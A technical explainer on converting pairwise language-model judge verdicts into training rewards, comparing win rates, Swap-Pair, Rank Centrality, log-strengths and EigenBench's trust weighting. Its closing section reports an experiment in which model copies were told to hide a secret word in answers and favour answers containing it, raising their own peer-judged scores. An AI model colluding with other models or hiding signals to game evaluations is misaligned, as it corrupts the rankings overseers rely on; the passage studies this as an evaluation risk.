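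Knockouts did better in some of their other results. With a different model as the evaluator, the models trained on one to four knockouts scored between 38.6 and 43.1 after one pass, against 35.5 for all pairs. On a set of medical questions, however, the two methods scored about the same, with knockouts between 51.1 and 52.5 and all pairs at 51.7. These results suggest that a few random knockouts can work about as well as all pairs, with fewer comparisons.

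### Both orders of every pair

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, provide better evidence because they repeated their training runs. They first tested judges that see all the candidates at once. One such judge picked A from three images, but switched to B when they added a fourth image, which was made for a different prompt and which the same judge rated 1.1 out of 10. For each set of images, they tried fifty inferior additions and checked whether the winner depended on which one they added. On five judges, the share of sets where it did was 22 to 31 percentage points higher than when the fifty additions were near-identical copies of one inferior image.

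When the judge sees only two images at a time, an extra image can't affect its verdict on another pair, but the extra image can still affect who has the most wins. In one group, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, so they tied on one win each, and A came first on the size of the margins. A fourth image, D, beat A but lost to B and C. B and C then had two wins each and A had one, so A no longer came first.

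Swap-Pair queries the judge about each pair in both orders, which takes 56 calls for eight images. It adds the judge's log-odds from the two answers, so a constant preference for the first image cancels. If the log-odds for x are 0.9 when x comes first and −0.3 when it comes second, the total is 0.6 and x wins. Counting the two answers as votes would give a tie, which happened in 45% of the closely matched pairs tested.

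The reward is the Copeland score, one point for each opponent beaten and half a point for each tie. With one final verdict per pair, this is the win rate multiplied by the number of opponents, so GRPO produces the same advantages from either. To select a single best image, Swap-Pair first drops any candidate if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. In the example, this removes D and keeps A as the winner. The training reward doesn't use this step.

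Chang and colleagues trained the image generator SD3.5-Medium 16 times with each reward. The judge was always Qwen3-VL-8B, and they measured how often HPSv2.1, a separate model of human preferences, preferred the trained generator's image to the original one's:

| Reward | Judge calls per group of 8 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All images in one message | 1 | 55.0% |
| Each image rated alone | 8 | 56.2% |
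| Three random knockouts | 21 | 60.4% |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 62.6% |
| All pairs, both orders as votes | 56 | 63.2% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 66.4% |

Runs with the same reward typically differed by 5 or 6 points, so a single run can establish little. Here the knockouts scored slightly below all pairs in one order, but the gap could be chance. Swap-Pair beat the knockouts by 6.0 points (95% interval 2.1 to 9.9). With 24 runs each, Swap-Pair beat all pairs in one order by 3.4 points (interval 0.5 to 6.4). Human raters preferred Swap-Pair's images to those from one-order training 54.6% of the time.

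The last three rewards in the table all compare every pair and count wins, so the improvement came from better verdicts rather than from a better way of combining them. When the judge saw each pair in only one order, the image shown first won 62.5% of the time. The implementation always showed the earlier sample first, so the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last, regardless of quality. Subtracting the group mean can't remove this bias, because the bias differs between members of the group.

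### Judge calls and opponents

The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the group size for rings, pivots and knockouts, but with its square for all pairs. The table gives the number of judge calls per prompt and shows whether the responses face comparable opponents:

| Recipe | Group size | Judge calls | Reward | Are opponents comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-GRPO, all pairs | G | G(G−1)/2 in one order | Win rate | Yes, the graph is complete |
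| Swap-Pair, all pairs | 8 | 56 | Copeland score | Yes, the graph is complete |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, ring | 16 | 16 | Average of two ratings, plus length terms | No, each response has its own two neighbours |
| Random pivot | 8 | 14 | Average rating | Yes, except for the pivot |
| ArenaRL, seeded knockout | 8 | 28 | Rank | No, they depend on the seeding and earlier results |
| Tournament-GRPO, three knockouts | 8 | 21 | Points for wins | Only on average over the random draws |

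## What would a spectral score change in the reward?

Most training recipes reward a response for its wins, its rank or its average rating. A developer could keep the same judge and pairs but compute a spectral score from the verdicts instead. We can calculate how this would change the rewards of responses A, B, C and D, but calculation alone can't show whether the trained model would be better.

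### Strength or log-strength

Suppose a judge compares all six pairs so often that the win fractions match the BTL probabilities. Rank Centrality then gives scores of 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. The developer can use them as rewards directly or take their logarithms first. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
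| Win rate | 1.33 | 0.47 | −0.47 | −1.33 |
| Logarithm of the spectral score | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Spectral score | 1.59 | 0.09 | −0.65 | −1.03 |

The first two rows differ by at most 0.02, so replacing the average with an eigenvector changes almost nothing if we take the logarithm. Without the logarithm, B's advantage falls from 0.45 to 0.09, so training would hardly reinforce the second-best response. The logarithm is also the natural choice for replacing a standard reward model, because such a model outputs log-strengths.

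The win rate and the log-strength are so close here because the logistic function is nearly straight over moderate differences in log-strength. They differ more if one response is far from the rest. Suppose D is nonsense, with a strength of 0.01, so that it beats A about once in 800 comparisons:

| Reward | A | B | C | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 1.05 | 0.54 | 0.03 | −1.62 |
| Logarithm of the spectral score | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.30 | −1.70 |
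| Spectral score | 1.52 | 0.17 | −0.51 | −1.18 |

All three rewards put the responses in the same order, but training makes C more likely with the log-strength, leaves it almost unchanged with the win rate, and makes it less likely with the raw score. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, points out that GRPO reinforces a response only if its reward is above the group's average, and warns that ranking errors therefore mislead training. The spacing between rewards can also change which responses are reinforced, even when the ranking is correct, because it moves the average.

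The log-strength is hard to estimate in this example. With nine comparisons per pair, the nonsense response loses all 27 of its comparisons about 92% of the time. Its estimated log-strength is then minus infinity unless the developer adds a correction, and the choice of correction determines how far below the other responses it falls.

### What each spacing encourages

If a model could produce any response at will, the spacing would not affect what it should aim for. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the BTL model, every increasing transformation of the win probability has the same best generator, which always gives the strongest response. Real models have less control over their output, and training may have to choose between a steady habit and a risky one. The table compares three habits:

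| What the model produces | Average strength | Average log-strength | Win rate against strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always strength 4 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Strength 10 or strength 1, equally often | 5.5 | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Strength 8 nine times in ten, otherwise 0.001 | 7.2 | 1.18 | 0.60 |

The raw spectral score ranks both gambles above the steady habit because a few excellent responses raise the average and a failure can't lower a response's strength below zero. The log-strength ranks the steady habit first because a disaster lowers the average sharply. The win rate ranks the first gamble below the steady habit but the second above it, since even a terrible response can do no worse than lose its comparisons.

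GRPO may remove much of this difference between log-strengths and win rates. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives an example in which one action always earns 0, while another earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. The win rate favours the second action. Training with GRPO also led to the second action in all 20 runs, even though it used the actual rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages most in the groups that contain the large loss. Training led to the first action only when the rewards were not divided in this way.

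If training includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the spacing also affects the exact optimum. Suppose we set the penalty's weight so that the probability of A relative to D grows eightfold. With log-strengths, the probability of each response doubles relative to the next one down. With win rates, the factors are also close to two. With raw spectral scores, the factors are 3.3 for A relative to B, 1.8 for B relative to C, and only 1.3 for C relative to D.

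### One verdict per pair

A judge usually compares each pair in a group once or twice. With one verdict per pair in the running example, the verdicts contain no cycle about 59% of the time, but they give the true order only 17% of the time. When there is no cycle, we can infer an order from the verdicts but not the size of the gaps.

Suppose the verdicts give the order A, B, C, D. Uncorrected Rank Centrality then gives A the entire score, and if the developer adds ε imaginary wins to each side of every pair, the gaps depend on ε. The same six verdicts can therefore lead to any of these advantages:

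| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Spectral score, no correction | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Spectral score, ε = 0.1 | 1.72 | −0.38 | −0.63 | −0.71 |
| Spectral score, ε = 1 | 1.54 | 0.17 | −0.61 | −1.10 |
| Logarithm, ε = 0.1 | 1.56 | 0.12 | −0.60 | −1.09 |
| Logarithm, ε = 1 | 1.42 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −1.26 |

With the raw spectral score, the choice of ε determines whether training makes B more or less likely. As ε grows, all the corrected scores approach the even spacing of the win rate. That spacing is also a convention, but it involves no parameter to tune.

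If the verdicts contain a cycle, Rank Centrality can also give different scores to responses with the same number of wins, but under the BTL model these differences are noise.

### Getting real magnitudes

Repeated verdicts can show how much better one response is than another, but this takes many judge calls. With nine verdicts on each of the six pairs, or 54 calls, the large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.54 for the MLE of the log-strength gap between A and B, when the true gap is 0.69. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 1,600 calls for this one group. The repeated verdicts also have to vary. If a judge always returns the same verdict on a pair, nine calls give no more information than one.

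Disagreement between judges is another source of magnitudes. Pipitone, Houir Alami and colleagues (*zELO*, 2025) asked three language models which of two documents was more relevant to a search query. They recorded each answer as −1, 0 or 1 and averaged the three, which gives seven possible values instead of three. They then trained a smaller model to predict these averages, so it outputs a graded preference for any pair in a single call.

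A judge can also rate how much better or worse one response is than another. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes a five-point scale from "much better" to "much worse", with values from 2 to −2. Averaging these values, weighted by the probabilities the judge assigns to them, gives a finer measure than taking the most likely one.

Filling the win-fraction matrix takes the fewest calls when each entry is the probability a judge assigns to one response being better than another. If these probabilities followed the BTL model exactly, six calls, one per pair, would recover the strengths of all four responses. But Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that when language models rate texts, their probabilities are often poorly calibrated and concentrated on one answer.

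Suppose a judge is overconfident and doubles all log-odds, so that odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1 and odds of 8 to 1 become 64 to 1. The gaps in log-strength also double, but GRPO cancels the doubling when it standardises the rewards. With the win rate, the advantages barely change, and B's rises from 0.47 to 0.48. With the raw spectral score, B's advantage drops from 0.09 to −0.21, so training would now make the second-best response less likely. This is another reason to take the logarithm of the score. Real overconfidence may be less uniform, in which case standardising would not remove it completely.

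### Labels for a reward model

A developer could also use spectral scores as labels for training a reward model. But most preference datasets consist of separate pairs, each with one verdict, and no matrix method can put the responses in separate pairs on a common scale. Licht and colleagues note that their own datasets are connected, unlike standard preference data.

With ε = 1, Rank Centrality gives every winner a score of 2/3 and every loser 1/3. After taking logarithms and centring each pair on zero, the labels are 0.35 and −0.35. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would contain 10,000 copies of these two labels. If a network learns to predict them by minimising squared error, its best prediction for a response that wins with probability p is

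0.35 × (2p − 1).

This is a rescaled win rate, much like the output of the classifier that Sun and colleagues propose. Training directly on the pairs with the standard logistic loss would estimate log-strengths, so a spectral step would only lose information.

The network links the pairs through features that responses share. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to Springall, who in 1973 wrote each item's log-strength as a weighted sum of its features. If response i has features f_i1, f_i2 and so on, with weights β_1, β_2 and so on, then

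P(i beats j) = σ( Σ_k β_k (f_ik − f_jk) ).

For example, correct arithmetic may beat wrong arithmetic in one pair, and a clear explanation may beat a muddled one in another. No comparison connects the two pairs, but the network can use them together to score a response that is both correct and clear. A modern reward model learns its features instead of receiving a list, but it links pairs in the same way.

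To test whether the comparison graph matters when a network learns from pairs, Licht and colleagues trained on highly connected and on disconnected sets of comparisons with the same number of texts. They found no significant or consistent difference. This suggests that a network can relate texts mostly through their shared features, even when no chain of comparisons connects them, at least for short political texts that all lie on one scale.

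### Scoring first and regression second

To get useful spectral labels, a developer would need to collect data differently. For each prompt, the language model would generate several responses, and a judge would compare enough pairs to connect all the responses. The developer would compute spectral scores within each prompt and train a network to predict their logarithms from the prompt and the response. The trained network would score single responses without a judge.

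Pipitone and colleagues used this two-stage design to train a reranker, a model that rates how relevant a document is to a search query. They used a maximum likelihood fit instead of an eigenvector. Their data covered 112,000 queries with 100 documents each. Comparing all 4,950 pairs for every query was impractical, so they made 400 comparisons per query with the small pairwise model they had trained on the three judges' averages.

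They chose the pairs by arranging the documents in four random rings and combining them, so that each document was compared with about eight others. This design keeps the graph connected, spreads the comparisons evenly across documents and keeps the paths between them short. Of the four designs they tried, it produced scores closest to those from the full table. They then fitted Thurstone's model, which matched their data better than BTL, and trained the reranker on the scores by minimising squared error.

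The larger of their two rerankers scored 0.768 on a measure of how well the top ten results are ordered, compared with 0.709 for a commercial model from Cohere. The recipe can therefore produce a strong scorer, but it is unclear whether the scoring stage helped, because the rerankers were compared with other companies' models and not with a network trained directly on the same verdicts.

Licht and colleagues made that comparison and found that training directly on the pairs worked better. Their texts were survey answers about immigration, campaign advertisements and speeches in Congress, which people had compared for fear, negativity and grandstanding. They trained one network on the pairs with the logistic loss and another on BTL scores fitted to the same pairs. The network trained on scores needed more data, and its error did not fall steadily as the data grew.

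A likely reason is that the first stage discards the uncertainty in the scores. A score based on three comparisons then counts as much as one based on three hundred, and squared error penalises the network for not reproducing the noise in the scores. The developer could use the variance formulas for the MLE and Rank Centrality to give precise scores more weight. Direct training does this automatically, since each comparison adds its own term to the loss.

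The two-stage design also concentrates the budget on fewer prompts. With 32 comparisons, a developer can link 16 responses to the same prompt in a comparison graph, or collect one verdict on each of 32 prompts. Pipitone and colleagues bought verdicts from large models on only one pair per query in the first round, because they judged that the small model would learn more from a new query than from another pair for the same one. Only the cheap pairwise model made 400 comparisons per query. A spectral first stage therefore seems most practical when comparisons are very cheap.

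### The offset between prompts

Comparing responses only within each prompt determines their scores up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts. Pipitone and colleagues make the scores for each query sum to zero, which implicitly assumes that the average document is equally relevant to every query. Some documents then get high scores even when none is relevant to the query. ZeroEntropy's *Paper TLDR* (2025), the company's summary of the method, lists calibration across queries as one component.

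The same convention can give one response contradictory labels, because the label depends on which other responses were sampled with it. A response of strength 8 gets a centred log-strength of 1.04 when the others in its group have strengths 4, 2 and 1, but −1.04 when they have strengths 64, 32 and 16. A network trained on both groups would score the response as average.

GRPO removes this constant, so a reward model for GRPO doesn't need to learn it. The regression can ignore it as well. If e_i is the difference between the network's output and the label for response i, and ē is the average difference over the n responses to that prompt, the developer can minimise

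Σ_i (e_i − ē)² = (1/n) Σ (e_i − e_j)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The right side contains only errors in the gaps between responses, so the network is free to choose any offset. This would also remove the contradiction between the two groups in the example.

The offset matters if the developer wants to compare answers to different prompts, for instance to keep only the best training examples. *ToolRM* (2025) adds a penalty that keeps a reward model's outputs centred on zero. This sets the offset by convention, but it can't show which prompts have better answers.

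Comparisons across prompts can supply the missing information. *Introspective X Training* (2026) uses a judge to compare training documents by how useful they would be, with seven comparisons per document, and then puts the whole collection on one scale with a single BTL fit. Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts improved their reward models substantially, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar. Their judge was another reward model, which already scored responses to all prompts on one scale, whereas a person may find it much harder to say whether a good poem is better than a good proof.

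### When is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward only has to put responses in the right order. If so, it doesn't matter whether the reward is a spectral score or its logarithm, since both give the same order. But their experiments used each reward model to pick the best of 500 samples, which depends only on the order. They avoided reinforcement learning because of the resources it requires, so their results don't show whether the gaps between scores matter in that setting.

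*J1* (2025) trains a judge to rate single responses using only the order of its ratings. The judge gets a reward of 1 if its ratings of two responses agree with the known verdict. Ratings of 7 and 6 earn the same reward as ratings of 9 and 2, so the judge doesn't learn from this reward how large the gap should be. Its ratings may be excellent for choosing between responses, yet the gaps between them may be arbitrary when GRPO uses them as rewards.

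*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gaps between scores can determine how fast training works. The paper defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs it ranks correctly, and its reward variance as how widely its scores differ across the responses a language model is likely to produce. If the variance is low, the gradient is small and stays small. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

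They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The raw spectral score could have this problem when one response is far stronger than the rest. With strengths of 1,000, 4, 2 and 1, it gives the last three almost the same reward, so a model that rarely produces the best response has little to learn from. GRPO restores the overall scale of the rewards within each group but leaves their spacing uneven.

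The developer can keep only the order of the responses by converting rewards to ranks within each group. Yu proves that if all pairs are compared without error, any increasing transformation of the underlying reward leaves the win rate unchanged. GRPO's usual advantages stay the same only when the rewards are shifted or rescaled. Using ranks therefore gives the same result for strengths and log-strengths, but it also treats a group of near-identical responses like one with large differences.

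In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training language models on the ranks of a reward model's scores. The best of eight responses gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. They compared an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way with one trained by ordinary GRPO, using GPT-5 as the judge. At the same number of training steps, the rank-trained model won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat.

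The results suggest that training can work without the gaps between a reward model's scores, but they don't isolate the effect of spacing. Under Choi and colleagues' formula, the average squared advantage for groups of eight is 1.71 times as large as in GRPO. The rank-trained model therefore took larger steps, which could explain some of its faster progress. A fair test of spacing alone would use advantages running from 1.53 to −1.53, which have the same standard deviation as GRPO's.

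## Have spectral scores been tried on model outputs, and with what result?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Judge*, trained a language model with Rank Centrality scores as the reward, and it did worse than the same model trained with win rates. But the algorithm printed in the paper gives the largest reward to the worst response, so the result is weak evidence about spectral scores unless the code differed from the printed version. Researchers have also used eigenvectors to rank conference papers from a model's verdicts, and to set how much each language model's verdicts count when models judge one another.

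### A training experiment with Rank Centrality

Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared every pair of responses in a group and recorded a win, loss or tie. The researchers tried several rules for converting verdicts of this kind into rewards.

The paper's own rule, Topological Consensus Rewards, treats each verdict as an arrow from the winner to the loser and deletes the fewest arrows needed to remove all preference cycles. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. Finding the smallest set of arrows to delete is hard for large groups, so the later version of the paper, retitled *Voting with the Graph*, uses a fast approximation.

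That version compares the rules on Arena-Hard 2.0, a benchmark of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator. The scores are averages over five random seeds:

| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 |
| Rank Centrality | 49.9 |
| Plackett–Luce (the MLE, for pairs) | 51.5 |
| Win rate | 51.6 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 |
| Cycle removal | 52.9 |

The standard deviation between seeds was close to 1 point, so the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 0.6, and a gap smaller than about 1.5 points could easily be chance. Rank Centrality fell 1.7 points below the win rate, slightly more than that threshold, while HodgeRank and cycle removal beat the win rate by smaller margins that could easily be chance.

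Scores also varied between batches of runs. In a separate comparison of judge prompts, the main experiment's prompt gave scores of 50.6 for the win rate and 51.8 for cycle removal, each about a point lower than in the main experiment. Rank Centrality would be only 0.7 points behind this lower win-rate score.

### The direction of the walk

In Rank Centrality, the walk moves from an item to those that beat it. The printed algorithm builds a matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if response i beat response j, adds a small number ε to every entry, and divides each row by its sum. A walk with these transition probabilities moves in the opposite direction, from winners to losers.

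Suppose A beats B and C, and B beats C. From A, the walk goes to B or C with equal probability, and from B it goes to C. C beat nothing, so its row contains only ε's, and the walk goes from there to any of the three at random. For very small ε, the stationary distribution satisfies

π_A = π_C / 3, π_B = π_A / 2 + π_C / 3, and π_C = π_A / 2 + π_B + π_C / 3.

The solution is 0.18 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.55 for C, so C, the worst response, scores about three times as high as A, the best.

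For four responses that the judge ranks A, B, C, D without a cycle, GRPO would turn the rewards into these advantages:

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk as printed | −0.93 | −0.64 | −0.07 | 1.65 |
| Walk reversed | 1.65 | −0.07 | −0.64 | −0.93 |
| Walk reversed, logarithm | 1.53 | 0.19 | −0.58 | −1.14 |
| Win rate | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

Reversing the walk would fix the order but would not produce the original Rank Centrality. Apart from ε, the reversed version is Dwork's MC2, which fails to recover the true strengths. The paper also uses the scores as rewards without taking logarithms. With the reversed walk, training on these raw scores would slightly discourage the second-best response, while training on their logarithms would encourage it.

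It is unknown whether the code had the same error. The printed algorithms can't match the code exactly, because the one for Plackett–Luce also fails as written. Its reward is the logarithm of the fitted strength, which is minus infinity for a response with no wins, and every group without ties or cycles contains such a response. That reward still scored 51.5, so the code must have handled this case somehow.

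The score of 49.9 doesn't settle whether the code was right either. Rewarding the worst response should make a model worse, and this model scored 0.8 points higher than the untrained one, which suggests that the code was right. But in the paper's first version, each score was the highest that any checkpoint reached during training. If the later experiment followed the same rule, a model that deteriorated from the start could still score about the same as the untrained model.

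The experiment is weak evidence about spectral rewards because the low score could come from a reversed walk, the uneven spacing of raw spectral scores, or partly from chance. Rerunning it with the walk in the right direction, with and without taking logarithms of the scores, would distinguish these explanations.

### Three rewards that are almost the same

HodgeRank beat the win rate by 0.9 points, but the gain can't come from combining verdicts better. When a judge compares every pair once and a tie counts as half a win, HodgeRank scores are just the win rates shifted and rescaled, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

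The difference must come from chance or from the treatment of ties. Suppose B beats C and D, C beats D, and A ties with all three. If ties count as half, A and C share the middle position with an advantage of 0 each. If the win-rate reward gives no credit for ties, A has no wins and shares last place with D, at −0.90. This could matter if the judge often answers "tie", but counting ties as half in the win-rate reward would easily remove the difference.

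Cycle removal also gives the same advantages as HodgeRank in any group without a cycle, because it deletes nothing and both rewards then depend only on wins minus losses. It can only help in groups that contain cycles, where the choice of which verdict to delete is sometimes arbitrary. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, deleting any one verdict breaks the cycle. Deleting C's win over A gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and −1, while deleting A's win over B gives them −1, 1 and 0. The win rate gives all three the same reward, which seems more sensible when the verdicts favour none of them.

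The first version of the paper also tested cruder ways of breaking cycles. Deleting a random verdict from each cycle scored 51.6 and reversing one scored 51.0, compared with 51.2 for the win rate and 52.7 for deleting the smallest possible set of verdicts. Each figure is the score of the best checkpoint from two runs, so the comparison can't establish that it matters which verdicts are deleted or reversed.

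Liu and colleagues also support their method with simulations in which the responses have a true order and each verdict is wrong independently with the same probability. In groups of 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the verdicts the method deleted were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts. This is a good result if judges make mistakes in that way. We can check whether they do from the share of groups that contain a cycle.

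### How often judges contradict themselves

Liu and colleagues measured cycles on RewardBench 2, a test set with one good and three worse responses to each prompt. Depending on the judge, 5% to 9% of the four-response groups contained a cycle. If the judges had picked every winner at random, the share would have been 62.5%.

These cycle rates are too low for the mistakes to be mostly independent. In the first version of the paper, Qwen3-32B, using the prompt that later became standard, failed to pick the good response in about 14% of its comparisons with a worse one. If each verdict independently had a 14% chance of contradicting a common order, about a third of the groups would contain a cycle. The measured share was 6.7%, which independent errors would produce at an error rate of about 2%.

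Ties explain part of the difference, because a tie counts as a mistake but can't be part of a cycle. But most of the wrong verdicts are probably consistent with one another. For example, a judge that always prefers longer responses may often be wrong and still never produce a cycle. Removing cycles can't correct such mistakes, and neither can a spectral score or any other rule that uses only the verdicts.

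A low cycle rate can even indicate a less useful judge. When Qwen3-32B was prompted to answer "tie" whenever it was in doubt, its cycle rate fell to 2.3%, the lowest of the four prompts compared, but its accuracy also fell, to 76.8%. Developers should therefore report the share of ties and the accuracy along with the cycle rate.

Larger groups are also more likely to contain a cycle. If each verdict had an independent 2.3% chance of being wrong, about 7% of groups of four would contain a cycle, compared with about 38% of groups of eight. Responses sampled from one model may also be harder to tell apart than those in RewardBench 2, so cycles could be more common in training than these measurements suggest.

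*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's preferences among three responses formed a cycle, which would happen 25% of the time with coin tosses. The judges were five small commercial models, tested without ties. When a judge saw the two responses being compared at once, its cycle rate was between 5% and 15%. When it wrote a separate reflection on each response before comparing them, the rate fell to between 3% and 6%. GPT-4.1 Nano improved the most, from 15% to 5%.

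The same change reduced position bias in most of the judges. GPT-4.1 Nano picked whichever response came first in both orders for 42% of pairs without the reflections and 24% with them, but GPT-4o Mini became slightly more likely to favour the first response. A developer who wants fewer contradictions can therefore improve the verdicts before looking for a better way to combine them.

### Ranking conference papers

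*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared eigenvector methods with the BTL model on a large, sparse table of comparisons among 634 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. People wrote the papers, and a model supplied only the verdicts.

Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read the titles and abstracts of two papers and choose the better one. It compared 5% of all possible pairs, or about 10,000, which gives each paper about 32 comparisons. They chose some pairs because the papers covered similar topics and others at random. They then combined the verdicts in several ways and compared each ranking with the average scores from the conference's human reviewers:

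| Method | Rank correlation with reviewers | Precision in the top 20 | Correct accept-or-reject decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.407 | 0.458 | 70.7% |
| PageRank | 0.409 | 0.541 | 71.6% |
| BTL, maximum likelihood | 0.409 | 0.708 | 71.9% |
| BTL with a prior | 0.412 | 0.586 | 71.9% |

Over the whole list, the methods' rank correlations are almost equal, and BTL made only two more correct decisions than PageRank among the 634 papers. The large differences are in the precision column, which measures whether the papers ranked near the top deserved to be there.

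That measure, called MAP@20, covers the first 20 places in the ranking. Each place that holds a paper above the acceptance threshold contributes the share of papers up to and including that place that are above the threshold. The score is the sum of these shares divided by 20, so it depends heavily on the first few places. If 17 of the 20 papers are above the threshold, the score is 0.85 when the other three come last and 0.59 when they come first.

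This makes the advantage of maximum likelihood less convincing. Adding a prior to the same BTL model lowered the measure from 0.708 to 0.586, although the correlation with the reviewers' scores rose slightly. That drop is nearly as large as the gap between maximum likelihood and PageRank, so a few papers may account for either difference. Zheng and colleagues also chose maximum likelihood after seeing these results, which came from the same 634 papers they used for their main evaluation.

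The eigenvector methods are still likely to do worse at the top, because PageRank and eigenvector centrality don't correct for missing pairs as the BTL model does, and 95% of the pairs in this table were missing. Rank Centrality does handle missing pairs, but the comparison left out both Rank Centrality and the win rate. The results are therefore a reason to avoid PageRank as a substitute for BTL, but they don't show how Rank Centrality would perform.

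### EigenBench and the weighting of judges

In EigenBench, Chang, Piff and colleagues use an eigenvector to measure how well language models follow a set of values, such as kindness, when people may disagree about which response is kinder. The models judge one another, and the judgments of models that the group rates highly count for more.

The input is a list of criteria, called a constitution, and a set of everyday questions, mostly from Reddit. Two models answer a question, and a third judges which answer fits the constitution better. The answering models aren't given the constitution, and the judge isn't given the names of the models that wrote the answers. Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and if it picks a different answer each time, the result counts as a tie.

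The next step is a version of the BTL model that allows ties. It describes each model j by a list of numbers v_j and each judge i by another list u_i, and sets the log-strength of model j in the eyes of judge i to

u_i · v_j,

the sum of the products of matching numbers. Two judges can therefore read the same constitution differently, for instance if one cares more about warmth and the other about consequences.

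From the fitted strengths, EigenBench computes a trust matrix T. Its entry T_ij is the probability that judge i would choose model j's answer as the best if it saw answers from all the models, including its own. Each row sums to one. The final scores t satisfy

t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij,

so t is a stationary distribution, as in Rank Centrality. Kamvar and colleagues introduced this calculation in 2003 under the name EigenTrust, to rate the members of peer-to-peer networks. If each judge passed its role to the model whose answer it liked best, t_j would be the share of time that model j spent as judge.

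In Rank Centrality, the matrix entry for i and j comes from comparing the two items, whereas in EigenBench it is i's rating of j. Responses don't rate each other, so EigenTrust can't turn a table of verdicts on responses into rewards, but it could help a developer with several judges decide how much weight to give each one.

### What EigenBench found

When eight models from 2025 were ranked using a constitution about universal kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, followed by Qwen 3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and Llama 4 Maverick came last. The models' ratings of themselves were very different from this ranking. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score for kindness but came sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score of the eight.

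The eigenvector probably had little effect on this ranking. The paper reports the trust scores as chess-style ratings, which convert back to weights of about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest, down to 9% for Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest. Equal weights would be 12.5% each. With weights this even, a plain average over the judges would give similar scores.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged one another's answers without seeing the solutions. The trust scores put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as their true accuracy. The worst models ranked last, but the most accurate model ranked third and the third most accurate ranked eighth.

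This is far better than a random order, but the trust scores were again close together, so the success may come more from the judges' verdicts than from the weighting. The test also favours methods that reward agreement, because good models tend to agree on a science question's one correct answer, while bad models can be wrong in different ways. On questions of value, the majority view may only reflect a shared taste.

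For kindness, the paper compared the models' judgments with those of seven people, including some of its authors. It measured the distance between two judges by summing the differences between the shares of trust they gave each model. The average distance was 0.313 both between two people and between a person and a model, and the paper concludes that models approximate human judgments about as closely as people approximate each other's.

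But the formula for pairs of people includes each person's distance to themselves, which is always zero. Without these zeros, the average distance between two people rises to 0.366, so the people were closer to the models than to each other. Sampling error may explain this, since each person judged only about 50 scenarios, and the distance between two people includes sampling error from both of them, while the distance from a person to a model includes it from only one person. The comparison is also between individual judges, so it doesn't test whether weighting judges by an eigenvector is better than averaging them.

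EigenBench can also test whether training has changed a model's character. Chang and colleagues used a constitution about being loving to compare three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with three other small models. The original version scored 1426, the lowest of the six. A version fine-tuned on the constitution scored 1573, and one given the constitution only in its prompt scored 1579. They used the scores to measure the effect of the training, not as a reward during it.

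### The risk of rewarding consensus

EigenTrust assumes that models that follow a constitution better are better judges of it. Chang and colleagues doubt that this always holds. They think kind models are probably better at recognising kindness, but plainspoken models may not be better at recognising plain speech.

If the assumption fails, the eigenvector can amplify a shared bias. Suppose half the models form a bloc and give 90% of their trust to members of the bloc, while the other half divide their trust equally between the two halves. A plain average over all judges gives the bloc 70% of the trust. The eigenvector gives it a share s that satisfies

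s = 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s),

which is 83%, because the bloc's high score increases the weight of its own verdicts. The members don't need to conspire for this to happen. Models trained on similar data, or on one another's outputs, could share a preference for the same style.

Chang and colleagues tested deliberate collusion by telling copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to put a secret word in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. They added as many as five of these copies to a group of three ordinary personas. The copies' scores rose quickly as more were added, while the scores of the three ordinary personas hardly changed relative to one another. The copies sometimes ignored the instruction, and Chang and colleagues expect that with a more forceful prompt the copies would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority.

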